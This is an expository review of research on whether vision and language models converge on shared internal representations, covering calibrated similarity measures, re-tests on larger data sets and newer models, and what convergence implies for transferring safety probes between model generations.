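Huh and colleagues offer one concrete candidate for the endpoint, in an idealised world. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of data records every event in exactly one way, with nothing lost and no two events looking the same. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. If the world is smooth enough, the best representation f for this task satisfies

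f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b turn up together. Suppose lightning and thunder each make up 10% of observations. If they were unrelated, the pair would turn up 1% of the time. If it actually turns up 5% of the time, the logarithm is log 5, or about 1.6. Because each event has exactly one picture and one word, the probabilities are the same for pictures and for words, so a vision model and a language model arrive at the same table of dot products.

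"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests the idea on colours. It uses counts of how often pairs of colours appear within a few pixels of each other in small photographs, and language models' vectors for sentences containing colour words. Both sources give an arrangement of colours roughly like that of human colour perception.

Even in this ideal case, the models would share dot products but not coordinates, so a probe made for one could still fail on the other, as with the imaginary models P and Q. Doshi and colleagues draw the same distinction between similar geometry and shared coordinates. They trained a single model on two artificial languages, and it used the same coordinates for both only when the training data contained enough mixed-language sentences.

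Philosophers and others have questioned the word "Platonic". *Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence but objects that the mathematical endpoint is a statistic of the data, which doesn't justify framing it as an ideal reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, separate a modest reading, on which models approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality. They argue that similarity scores can't establish the strong reading, because two models that share an error will look just as similar as two that are both right. For example, both might have an internal state that usually responds to dogs but also responds to a horse in bad light. The modest reading is enough to predict whether models will resemble one another.

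### Stated limits and counterexamples

Huh and colleagues list several limits to the hypothesis. Pictures and text don't carry the same information. Language may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture may be unable to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." The mathematical argument holds strictly only when the inputs lose no information about the world. The paper suggests a weaker version in which two models converge only as far as their inputs share information and their capacity allows. In a preliminary test, the researchers had a language model shorten very detailed image descriptions to various lengths. The longer the caption, the more similar a language model's representation of it was to a vision model's representation of the image.

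Some fields show less convergence. Robotics has no standard way of representing the world, which "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" attributes partly to slow, expensive hardware that limits the training data. Systems built for a single purpose may never converge, since predicting a protein's shape and keeping a car in its lane may have little in common. Such systems can also do well with shortcuts unrelated to how the world is structured.

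They also concede that researchers may be causing some of the convergence. Developers tend to aim for human-like performance, and they prefer designs that run well on the available chips. This is a serious rival to the main explanation because it predicts the same rising scores. But if models are alike because their makers have similar habits, a new architecture or training method could make them diverge again, whereas convergence caused by the structure of the world should survive the change.

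### Comparing equals

The prediction that the next generation of models will be even more aligned "with each other" is about models of the same generation. It extends an experiment with 78 vision models that also compared contemporaries. Each group in the experiment contained models of about equal competence, so its average alignment score doesn't measure how similar those models are to weaker ones.

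The scattered weak models do say something about the comparison between weak and strong. If weak models differ from one another, they can't all closely resemble the strong ones. The mutual nearest-neighbour score makes this exact, because 1 − score behaves like an ordinary distance, and going from one weak model to another by way of a strong one can't be shorter than going directly. For weak models A and B and a strong model S, this means

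score(A, S) + score(B, S) ≤ 1 + score(A, B)

If A and B share 10% of their neighbours, their scores with S add up to at most 1.1, so at most one of them can score above 0.55. The same is true of any group of weak models that share 10% with one another. The limit is loose when all scores are low, as they are between vision and language models, and the distance between weak and strong models then has to be measured.

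Weak models could differ from strong ones even if all of them were approximating the same thing. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, treat each representation as a common signal plus the model's own bias and noise that shrinks with more data. In support, they find that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. Suppose a weak model's representation has a correlation of 0.5 with the common signal and a strong model's has 0.9, with independent errors. Multiplying these correlations gives 0.81 between two strong models, 0.25 between two weak ones, and 0.45 between a weak one and a strong one. The weak model is closer to the strong one than to other weak models, but still far from it.

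Bansal and colleagues split the Anna Karenina scenario into two predictions. The first, "all roads lead to Rome", is that successful models are alike, and the second, "more is better", is that better models have better versions of the same representations that weaker models have. To test the second, they trained image classifiers on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images. Stitching early layers from the 25,000-image network into the 10,000-image one improved its performance. However, CKA, a measure of similarity, could fall as low as 0 between the 5,000-image and 25,000-image networks. A strong model's layers can therefore be useful to a weaker model even when CKA shows no similarity. These were small classifiers with the same architecture and task, which is about as favourable a case as there is.

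Convergence among frontier models requires only the first of these predictions. Continuity between successive generations is closer to the second, and the finding that weak models represent data differently from one another is some evidence against it.

### Reactions

Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it "obviously wrong". The best-known sceptic is Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors. "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about," Efros said. He objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while most of what people encounter is hard to translate from one medium to another. He says this is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

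Christopher Wolfram, who studies the similarity of language models at the University of Chicago, raised a related concern about relying on one data set, since nobody knows what a more unusual one would show. Isola accepts that the matter is unsettled, but finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not, because science looks for universals. That is a sensible way to choose what to explain, but a worse way to test a claim about where all capable models are heading, because exceptions count as evidence too. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia doubts that any simple theory will cover systems with a trillion parameters.

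Bangachev and colleagues have since called the evidence that representations converge "overwhelming", but they say there is no consensus on what the representations converge to, and that the link with performance appears only in nearest-neighbour scores. They propose that representations converge to a sparse set of relations between objects and their attributes, such as the Golden Gate Bridge being both a tourist attraction and a piece of transport infrastructure. Efros pursued the objection about the Wikipedia captions as a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, which repeats the comparison of pictures and captions with millions of samples instead of 1,024.

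## Re-tests of convergence with calibrated scores, larger data sets and newer models

The 2024 evidence that vision and language models are converging came from comparing a few model families on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions and taking the best match among many pairs of layers. Researchers have since varied each of these choices and found that much of the result depends on them.

### Chance scores that grow with the model

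*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with model size even when two models have nothing in common. CKA compares two square tables of dot products, one for each model. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's vector with itself, which is always large. The other entries are dot products between the vectors of different inputs. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so these entries shrink relative to the diagonal as the number of dimensions grows. Eventually each table has a large diagonal and almost nothing else, and any two such tables look alike.

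Suppose both models assign independent random vectors of length d to n inputs. Gröger and colleagues prove that the top of the CKA fraction then averages d²/(n − 1), after scaling by a factor that cancels out. The bottom averages about d + d²/n, so

chance CKA ≈ (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

The chance score for nearest neighbours is simpler. Each of one model's k neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being on the other model's list, so the expected score is k/(n − 1), whatever the length of the vectors. The two measures compare as follows for the 1,024 inputs of the original experiment.

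| Vector length d | Chance CKA | Chance nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

If two models have vectors of different widths, the chance CKA is the square root of the product of the chance values for each width. A vision model of width 768 would score about 0.46 by chance against a language model of width 1,024, and about 0.62 against one of width 8,192, the width of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Larger language models usually have wider vectors, so raw CKA would rise with model size even if every model produced noise.

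Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their effective width is smaller than d and their chance scores are lower than those in the table, but still inflated. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models that shared a design and training recipe and differed only in width. On the same 1,024 pictures, the chance level rose with width (a correlation of 0.88). Even when two models share a signal that gives a true CKA of 0.25, the measured score approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed.

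Depth causes a separate problem, because the 2024 experiment kept only the best score among all pairs of layers. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 40 and 25 layers give 1,000. If the scores were independent chance results, the best of 100 would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper models. Deep models also tend to be wide, so the effects of depth and width add up.

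### Shuffling the captions

Null calibration means correcting a similarity score by the score that unrelated representations would get by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance score by shuffling. They compute the real score s, then pair the pictures with the wrong captions at random and compute it again, at least 200 times. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

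calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, suppose two pairs of models, one wide and one narrow, both have a raw CKA of 0.55. If the threshold is 0.50 for the wide pair and 0.15 for the narrow pair, their calibrated scores are 0.10 and 0.47.

To correct for depth, they repeat the whole search on every shuffle, applying the same wrong pairing to all layers and recording the best score among all pairs of layers. The real best score then has to beat the best scores that equally long searches produce by chance. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best doesn't work, because taking the best still favors pairs that scored high by chance.

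Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original pictures and captions, and then measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
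| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The rise of CKA with capability mostly disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained for the ordinary version of CKA. The rise in nearest-neighbour agreement was almost unchanged. This weakens later papers that reported convergence using CKA more than it weakens the 2024 paper, which relied on nearest neighbours.

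Gröger and colleagues then tested whether models that agree on which inputs are neighbours also agree on how close those neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs. Its scores were near 1 before calibration and about zero afterward. So a vision model and a language model may both place a harbour photograph near the same ten others without agreeing on the distances. Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. On this view, networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, and there is little evidence that they converge on a shared overall arrangement. Comparisons of language models with video models showed the same pattern, although the smaller video models showed no clear trend with either measure.

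### Ten neighbours among millions

The surviving result uses 10 neighbours out of 1,024 inputs, which is about 1% of the data. In a collection that small, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very near. Koepke and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between a picture and its closest match, measured with the vision model DINOv2, was 0.80 among 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and 0.91 among a million pictures. For captions, measured with a language model, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. Two models may therefore agree on a neighbour in the small collection only because the collection contains no closer one.

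One illustration uses a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, they make different but sensible choices. The vision model picks a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose.

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original items as queries and enlarged the comparison set, first to a million Wikipedia items and then to 15 million from a collection of web images. Agreement between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with neighbourhoods of 10 items (k = 10), and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Agreement stayed stable only when k grew in proportion to the comparison set, at 1% of its size, which is 150,000 neighbours among 15 million items.

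Chance agreement falls faster than the measured score as the set grows. A score of 0.135 among 1,024 items is about 14 times chance, while 0.008 among 15 million is about 12,000 times chance, so by that standard the evidence that the two models share something became stronger. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree on neighbours at every scale, so agreement below 1% shows only a partial, coarse resemblance, however far above chance it is. That seems right if the claim is that models approach one representation, but it doesn't show that the coarse resemblance is an illusion.

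They also checked whether any pair of models would show the same collapse. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA, reading the same captions, chose the same nearest neighbour about 60% of the time however large the set became, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35% to 45% of the time. While agreement between pictures and text fell about fifty-fold at k = 1, agreement between models of the same kind at most halved, so the fall isn't simply due to the task getting harder. The fall in agreement between pictures and text also persisted when the researchers repeated the search for the best layers at every scale, tried other models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, though the longer descriptions raised the scores.

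Another part of the decline does come from the measure. Real pictures and captions don't always match one to one. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of images per caption, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because each image's nearest neighbours were other images with the same caption. CKA on the same representations barely moved. The researchers treat the drop as a flaw in nearest-neighbour scores, since the models had not changed.

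To find out what vision and language models do share, they used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and gave the language models written descriptions of the pictures. They compared the models using CKA and representational similarity analysis, which is the rank correlation between two models' tables of distances and counts every pair of inputs equally. Between vision and language models, CKA reached 83–92% of the level that two vision models reach with each other, while rank correlation reached only 51–58%. The gap arises because the three largest directions of variation carry 80% of the weight in CKA. On those three directions alone, the rank correlation between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Adding all the smaller directions reduced it to 0.55. Each model used the smaller directions consistently, so they weren't noise, but the two models used them differently.

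### Newer language models

The 2024 paper predicted that language models would become more similar to vision models as they improved. To test this, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to 19 language models from the original study, relating each model's benchmark score to its nearest-neighbour agreement with the vision model DINOv2. They then used the line to predict the agreement of 36 newer language models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

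They measured the success of the predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line) / (squared errors of guessing the newer models' average)

A value of 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A negative value is worse than guessing.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R² on the original models | R² on newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
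| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the trend did not continue at all. Newer models that outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the strongest of the original 19, were either about as similar to DINOv2 as it was or less similar. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikitext, but many recent models score near the top of these tests, so they don't distinguish strong models well.

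Many of the 36 models had been through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which could have caused the result. Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the test on recent models without that training. The line failed again on the four benchmarks, with values from −1.34 to −5.11, and was now slightly worse than guessing on the other two. They also replaced nearest neighbours with null-calibrated CKA and null-calibrated rank correlation, and the predictions were worse than guessing on all six benchmarks. The CKA result means little because the original models had hardly any trend to continue. Rank correlation did show a substantial trend in the original models on HellaSwag and Wikitext, and newer models didn't follow it.

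This is the most direct test so far of the 2024 prediction, and it counts against it. If models were approaching a common endpoint, their similarity should keep rising, but it levelled off when ten-neighbour agreement was still far below 1. The language models might not be the cause of the plateau, though. DINOv2, the vision model, could itself limit how similar any language model can be to it. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues did not test what happens when vision and language models improve together. The captions could also be responsible. The trend test followed the original set-up, which used short Wikipedia captions, and elsewhere in the paper they show that these captions limit the similarity any language model can reach, since even a better model can't recover details that a caption leaves out.

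This trend also depends on the size of the collection. With a million items and k = 10, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared even among the original models, but it returned when the neighbourhood grew to 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the local agreement that survived Gröger's correction and the global agreement that did not both reflect the same coarse overlap. That explains why both measures find some similarity, but not why only one rises with capability. A more cautious reading is that the rise occurs at a particular scale, since it is clear in neighbourhoods of about 1% of the data, flatter at 10%, and absent in very small ones.

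### Close neighbours in 16 language models

All of these trends compare language models with other kinds of model. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models with one another, using 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text. They computed the rank correlation between two models' distances between sentences, then gave weight only to pairs that were close neighbours in at least one of the models.

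The correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, 0.31 within each sentence's 2,000 nearest neighbours, and about 0.10 within its 50 nearest. The models matched in placing a sentence about cooking far from one about tax law, but matched much less on which of two cooking sentences is closer to a third.

Some of this drop is expected. Close pairs have similar distances, so small disagreements can change their order, and correlations tend to shrink over a narrow range. Wu and Khosla show with synthetic data that their measure can also give the opposite result, with near-perfect local agreement and little global agreement, so the method doesn't guarantee the pattern they found.

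Wu and Khosla explain that this is compatible with the finding by Gröger and colleagues that local agreement survives and global agreement doesn't. Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows with capability, whereas Wu and Khosla asked which kind is higher within a given pair of models. Global agreement can be high without growing while local agreement is low but rising. The two papers also measured local agreement differently. Gröger and colleagues counted shared neighbours, and when they tested the distances between close neighbours, they too found no agreement beyond chance. Wu and Khosla measured the order of those distances, so their low figure is roughly what the earlier result would suggest.

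Wu and Khosla's score of 0.10 is harder to reconcile with another finding by Koepke and colleagues. Six language models read long descriptions of ImageNet photographs, and within each class of object they ordered the distances almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The texts were different, and Koepke and colleagues searched for the best-matching layers in each pair of models, while Wu and Khosla always used the next-to-last layer. Half of Wu and Khosla's 16 models were relatives of BERT, which are trained to fill in missing words or on similar tasks, and none had more than about 7 billion parameters. The low score may therefore be better evidence about the variety of small models than about rival developers' current models.

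Wu and Khosla also tested what the agreement depends on by giving one model the original sentences and the other model altered ones, then measuring how much the correlation fell. Adding or removing a negation, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and "A person is riding the bicycle", reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping the people in "The president advised the doctor" hardly changed it. So on sentences like these, the models' agreement depends largely on which words the sentences contain and little on who did what to whom. Safety tools may depend on distinctions of that kind, such as who is giving an instruction and who is receiving it. When both models read lists of invented words, the correlation was still 0.31, which can't come from a shared understanding of what the text means.

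### Similarity from shared data and tasks

If models converge because fewer representations work for more competent models, similarity should grow as they get better at their tasks. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested this in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* by training several image networks of four designs on ImageNet and comparing them after each of the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data. The networks reached nearly all of their eventual similarity within the first epoch, well before their accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this early similarity mostly to the statistics of the shared images and to the networks' designs.

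That is a serious rival to the competence explanation, but ImageNet's training set has more than a million pictures, so a network has already learned a great deal by the end of the first epoch. Language models see most of their training text only about once, so the finding has no obvious counterpart there. The networks also all learned from the same pictures, so the experiment can't explain similarity between a model of pictures and a model of text. When Kapoor and colleagues showed the networks unfamiliar kinds of images, the early layers remained similar but the deeper ones diverged, and they diverged more the stranger the images were. Similarity on ordinary inputs may therefore overstate similarity on unusual ones.

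In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models that shared anywhere from none to all of their training examples. More overlap generally meant a higher CKA. On the line fitted for classifiers of small photographs, CKA rose from about 0.45 with no shared examples to 0.57 with complete overlap. For small language models trained on Shakespeare, it rose from about 0.80 to 0.87. These are raw scores, but the models' width did not vary within an experiment, so width can't explain the rise. Most of the similarity was present with no overlap, presumably because both sets of examples came from the same source.

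In their other experiment, Li and colleagues kept the data the same and changed the task. They made 800,000 images that each combined a coloured shape with a digit. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, their CKA was close to 0. When both learned to identify the shape, digit and colour together, it was about 0.65. Shared inputs alone were therefore not enough to make the networks similar, at least when they were trained with labels. This result fits the competence explanation better than Kapoor's result does. However, in one set of classifiers, models that shared more categories were slightly less similar on familiar images.

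Li and colleagues worked only with small models and say that their results can't be applied directly to production systems. But all developers of large language models start by training a model to predict the next piece of text, and several use parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two such models might come to resemble each other because they were trained on the same web pages with the same objective.

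### What "the best models are converging" can mean

The convergence claim is best supported for rough groupings. Up to about the generation of Llama 3, language models with better scores also grouped captions more like vision models group pictures. This trend holds for null-calibrated nearest-neighbour scores when a neighbourhood is about 1% of the collection, but it has mostly stopped among newer models. The claim that CKA similarity between vision and language models grows with capability has lost most of its support, although the similarity itself is real. For the finest distinctions, measured by a few neighbours among millions, pictures and text show almost no agreement, and stronger language models do no better than weaker ones.

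None of these papers tests whether rival developers' language models are becoming more like one another. Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues plotted language models' capability against their similarity to vision models. Wu and Khosla averaged over their 16 language models without testing whether the stronger ones agreed more. The 2024 experiment did test this for 78 vision models, and it used a nearest-neighbour measure, which model width hardly affects, so its result may well hold after null calibration. For language models, the test would be to compare calibrated scores among strong models with those among weak ones, on the same texts and at several neighbourhood sizes. Outsiders can run this test on openly released models, but only the developers can run it on the strongest ones, whose internals they keep private.

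## Does approach to a common endpoint make each step small?

Even if calibrated tests showed that rival developers' strongest language models are becoming more alike, a developer couldn't conclude from this alone that findings about its current model will hold for its next one. Models heading for the same place can still change a lot along the way. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, support a policy proposal with a version of the argument that convergence keeps these changes small.

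### The case for small "analog" models

Upadhyay and colleagues want governments to require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and train on the same data. It would finish its training by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Outside researchers could use the analog to develop safety tools, which the laboratory could then apply to the full model. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

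The proposal depends on findings transferring upwards. Besides experiments that moved steering vectors between models of different sizes, Upadhyay and colleagues offer a general argument, which comes to this:

1. As models grow, their representations converge on a shared one.
2. Capabilities change smoothly with size.
3. Safety interventions act on directions in the representations, and these directions stay stable as models grow.
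4. So an intervention that works in a small model will also work in a much larger one.

An analog is a contemporary of the full model, not its predecessor, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If it worked, it would also cover a developer's next, larger model. Even if the general argument fails, the proposal could succeed because distillation might make an analog unusually similar to the full model.

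All four researchers work at the company Martian, and one led a transfer experiment they cite. These facts don't count against the argument, but they are reasons to check its sources.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared two tiny language models, each with a single layer, that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting point. Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from both models and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation between a feature and its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. This is good evidence that features recur when only the random starting point varies, but it isn't evidence about models of different sizes. Bricken and colleagues called it "the most minimal version of universality". They also noticed that some features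 resembled ones that other researchers had found in different models, but they did not measure how common this was. Upadhyay and colleagues miscite the paper when they write that it found thousands of shared features, with nearly a one-to-one match, in models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters.

Upadhyay and colleagues describe research that may suggest some steps are large. Small toy networks pack several features into each direction, and larger ones gradually give each feature its own, a change the paper calls a phase transition. If real models change in a similar way, a developer should expect a reorganisation of how features are represented at some size.

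Upadhyay and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues on convergence, who allowed that very small and very large models may differ internally. In their discussion of risks, Upadhyay and colleagues also concede that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale and that research on transfer from weaker to stronger models is still young. These concessions are hard to reconcile with their description of the transfer as reliable.

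### Smooth performance, different representations

The premise about smooth scaling concerns what models can do, and two models can perform almost identically with quite different representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a class of models that includes ordinary language models. Such a model computes a vector f(x) for the text so far, x, and has a vector g(y) for every possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)). If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, then under a mild condition an invertible linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's, and a developer could use that map to translate a probe from one model to the other.

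Two models can give nearly equal probabilities and still represent texts differently. For example, one model could arrange four tokens evenly around a circle in the order "cat", "dog", "bank", "river", and point the vector for each text towards the token that should come next. A second model could do the same with the order "cat", "bank", "dog", "river". If the token vectors in both models get longer while the text vectors stay fixed, each model becomes almost certain of the right token, so the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. But texts that should be followed by "cat" still point opposite the "bank" texts in the first model and opposite the "dog" texts in the second, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

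The proof relies on models being almost certain, but language models are often unsure of the next word, so real models with similar performance may differ less than the proof allows. Nielsen and colleagues did find that some classifiers of small photographs differed substantially despite performing about equally well. In their experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks were more alike. Smooth changes in performance seem compatible with either small or large changes inside the model.

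Even if a safety tool's performance changes smoothly from one model to the next, the tool itself may not transfer. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 language models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples for each model. Laws fitted to the smallest models in a family predicted the probe error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. These predictions should help developers plan, but they apply to new probes trained on the larger model. Wu and Wei start from the fact that developers have to retrain their probes with new labels whenever a new model comes out.

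### What the distance to an endpoint implies

Grant, for the sake of argument, that a common endpoint P exists, and let d measure how far apart two representations are. For d to be a true distance, it has to be zero only when two representations count as the same, and it has to be equal in both directions. It also has to obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For two successive models, it follows that

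|d(Mₖ, P) − d(Mₖ₊₁, P)| ≤ d(Mₖ, Mₖ₊₁) ≤ d(Mₖ, P) + d(Mₖ₊₁, P)

The step between the models is at least the difference between their distances to P and at most the sum.

Subtracting a similarity score from 1 often doesn't give a true distance. Suppose model A represents only one property of its inputs, model C represents only another, unrelated property, and model B represents both equally strongly. The CKA between B and each of the others is 0.71, but the CKA between A and C is 0. If 1 − CKA were the distance, A and C would be 1 apart, but the route through B would be only 0.59 long. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that the angle whose cosine is the CKA obeys the triangle inequality. In the example, A and C are 90° apart and B is 45° from each.

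Violations also occur in practice. Using an older correlation-based measure, Williams and colleagues found at least one violation for about 10% of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of image classifiers.

For mutual nearest neighbours, 1 − score is a true distance, but −log(score), which Huh and colleagues used to map their vision models, is not. If B shares half its neighbours with A and the other half with C, then A and C may share none, which makes −log(score) between them infinite. Choosing the best-matching layers separately for each pair of models can also break the triangle inequality, because A may match one layer of B while C matches another. To use the inequality, researchers have to pick one layer per model and use it in every comparison.

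The following example measures distance as 1 − score, so a model at a distance of 0.70 from P shares 30% of its neighbours with P. The last column assumes that a rival developer's model is equally far from P.

| Model | Distance to P | Smallest possible step from previous model | Largest possible step from previous model | Largest possible distance from rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0.70 | – | – | 1 |
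| M₂ | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| M₃ | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| M₄ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| M₅ | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Every model is closer to P than its predecessor, and by the end the two rivals share at least 70% of their neighbours, so a researcher comparing contemporary models would see convergence. But the step from M₃ to M₄ is at least 0.40, so these two models share at most 60% of their neighbours, and M₄ is at least as similar to its rival as to its own predecessor.

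The early steps could be even larger, although they look small in the second column. M₁ shares 30% of its neighbours with P and M₂ shares 35%, but these could be different neighbours, so M₁ and M₂ might have none in common. Only the last step has a useful bound, and even that allows a distance of up to 0.35.

Releasing models more often helps less than one might expect. In a sequence of n models,

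largest step ≥ (d(M₁, P) − d(Mₙ, P)) / (n − 1)

because the steps together have to cover the whole distance. The models in the table come 0.55 closer to P in four steps, so at least one step is 0.14 or more. With 55 steps, the minimum would fall to 0.01. But this is only the smallest value that the largest step could have. If the models reorganise between two particular releases, that step stays at 0.40 or more, however many releases come before and after it. Saved states from a single training run would probably catch such a change partway through, since training alters a model a little at a time. Separately trained models need not include one that is halfway.

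Continuity can also occur without convergence. Two developers' lineages may start 0.80 apart, with each new model at most 0.03 from its predecessor. After four steps, each lineage has moved at most 0.12, so their latest models are still at least 0.56 apart. Each developer could probably keep reusing much of what it learned from its own earlier models, but would have little reason to expect those lessons to apply to the other's models.

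### When convergence does imply small steps

Convergence implies continuity if both models are already close to the endpoint, later systems share that endpoint, and the similarity score covers the properties that safety work relies on.

To guarantee that successive models share 90% of their neighbours, their distances to P must add up to no more than 0.10, so each must share about 95% of its neighbours with P. These distances can't be measured directly, but comparing two contemporary models, A and B, gives a lower limit for at least one of them. The distance between A and B is at most the sum of their distances to P, so at least one of them must be at least half as far from P as A is from B, whatever P is.

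Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on reasoning problems and found an average nearest-neighbour similarity score of 0.435 between the trained models. Two models with that score are 0.565 apart, so at least one must be at least 0.28 from any endpoint they share. Most of these models were small, and all date from 2024 or earlier, so current frontier models may be closer to an endpoint if there is one. But similarity between models from the same period can't show that they are close to an endpoint, because they may share an arrangement that later models lack.

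Sharing an endpoint is a separate requirement, because a change in training could move it. If Mₖ is approaching P and Mₖ₊₁ is approaching a different endpoint P′, the distance between P and P′ has to be added to the upper limit:

d(Mₖ, Mₖ₊₁) ≤ d(Mₖ, P) + d(P, P′) + d(P′, Mₖ₊₁)

If two successive models are each 0.05 from their own endpoints and the endpoints are 0.50 apart, the step between them is still between 0.40 and 0.60. Huh and colleagues expect special-purpose shortcuts to matter more if energy or computing power starts to limit scaling, which is one reason not to assume a fixed endpoint. The plateau in similarity between newer language models and vision models is another, though it may have other causes.

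In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) interpret linear CKA as a measure of how well linear readouts from two models agree. For any target, such as whether a request is sincere, each model has a best linear readout. Linear CKA is the agreement between the two models' readouts, averaged over random targets and scaled to run from 0 to 1.

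A safety probe reads one target, and agreement on that target may be far below the average agreement across targets. The damaged version of model P has a CKA of 0.95 with the original, but their agreement on the target "asleep or awake" is exactly zero. Harvey and colleagues show how to calculate the best and worst cases over all targets, and they suggest that comparing agreement on a single target may be useful when researchers have a specific question. That seems the right kind of comparison for safety work, but it needs labelled examples of the property and can't be done until the next model exists.

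Agreement also seems to depend on the stage of processing. Usama and Chang gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. In each model, they located the first layer from which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process inputs should apply across models, but findings about how models reach answers probably won't.

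The size of this gap is uncertain. These are raw CKA scores, which can be high by chance. Untrained models scored higher with one another than trained models did (0.864 against 0.612), so much of the early agreement may come from the models' shared design. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers generally, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

They also tested whether models shared information about whether an answer was correct. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's success with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the corresponding directions changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. Two models may therefore share some information without using it much to answer, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that the same intervention will change both.

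### What contemporaries can share

Convergence among contemporaries would still be useful to safety researchers. If rival developers' models work in similar ways, one developer's discovery of a failure gives the others a reason to look for it, and a method for detecting it may need only small changes to work on their models. A developer that is behind may gain even more, because if capability largely determines how models represent things, the leader's current model is a preview of the follower's next one, though the most capable model has no such preview.

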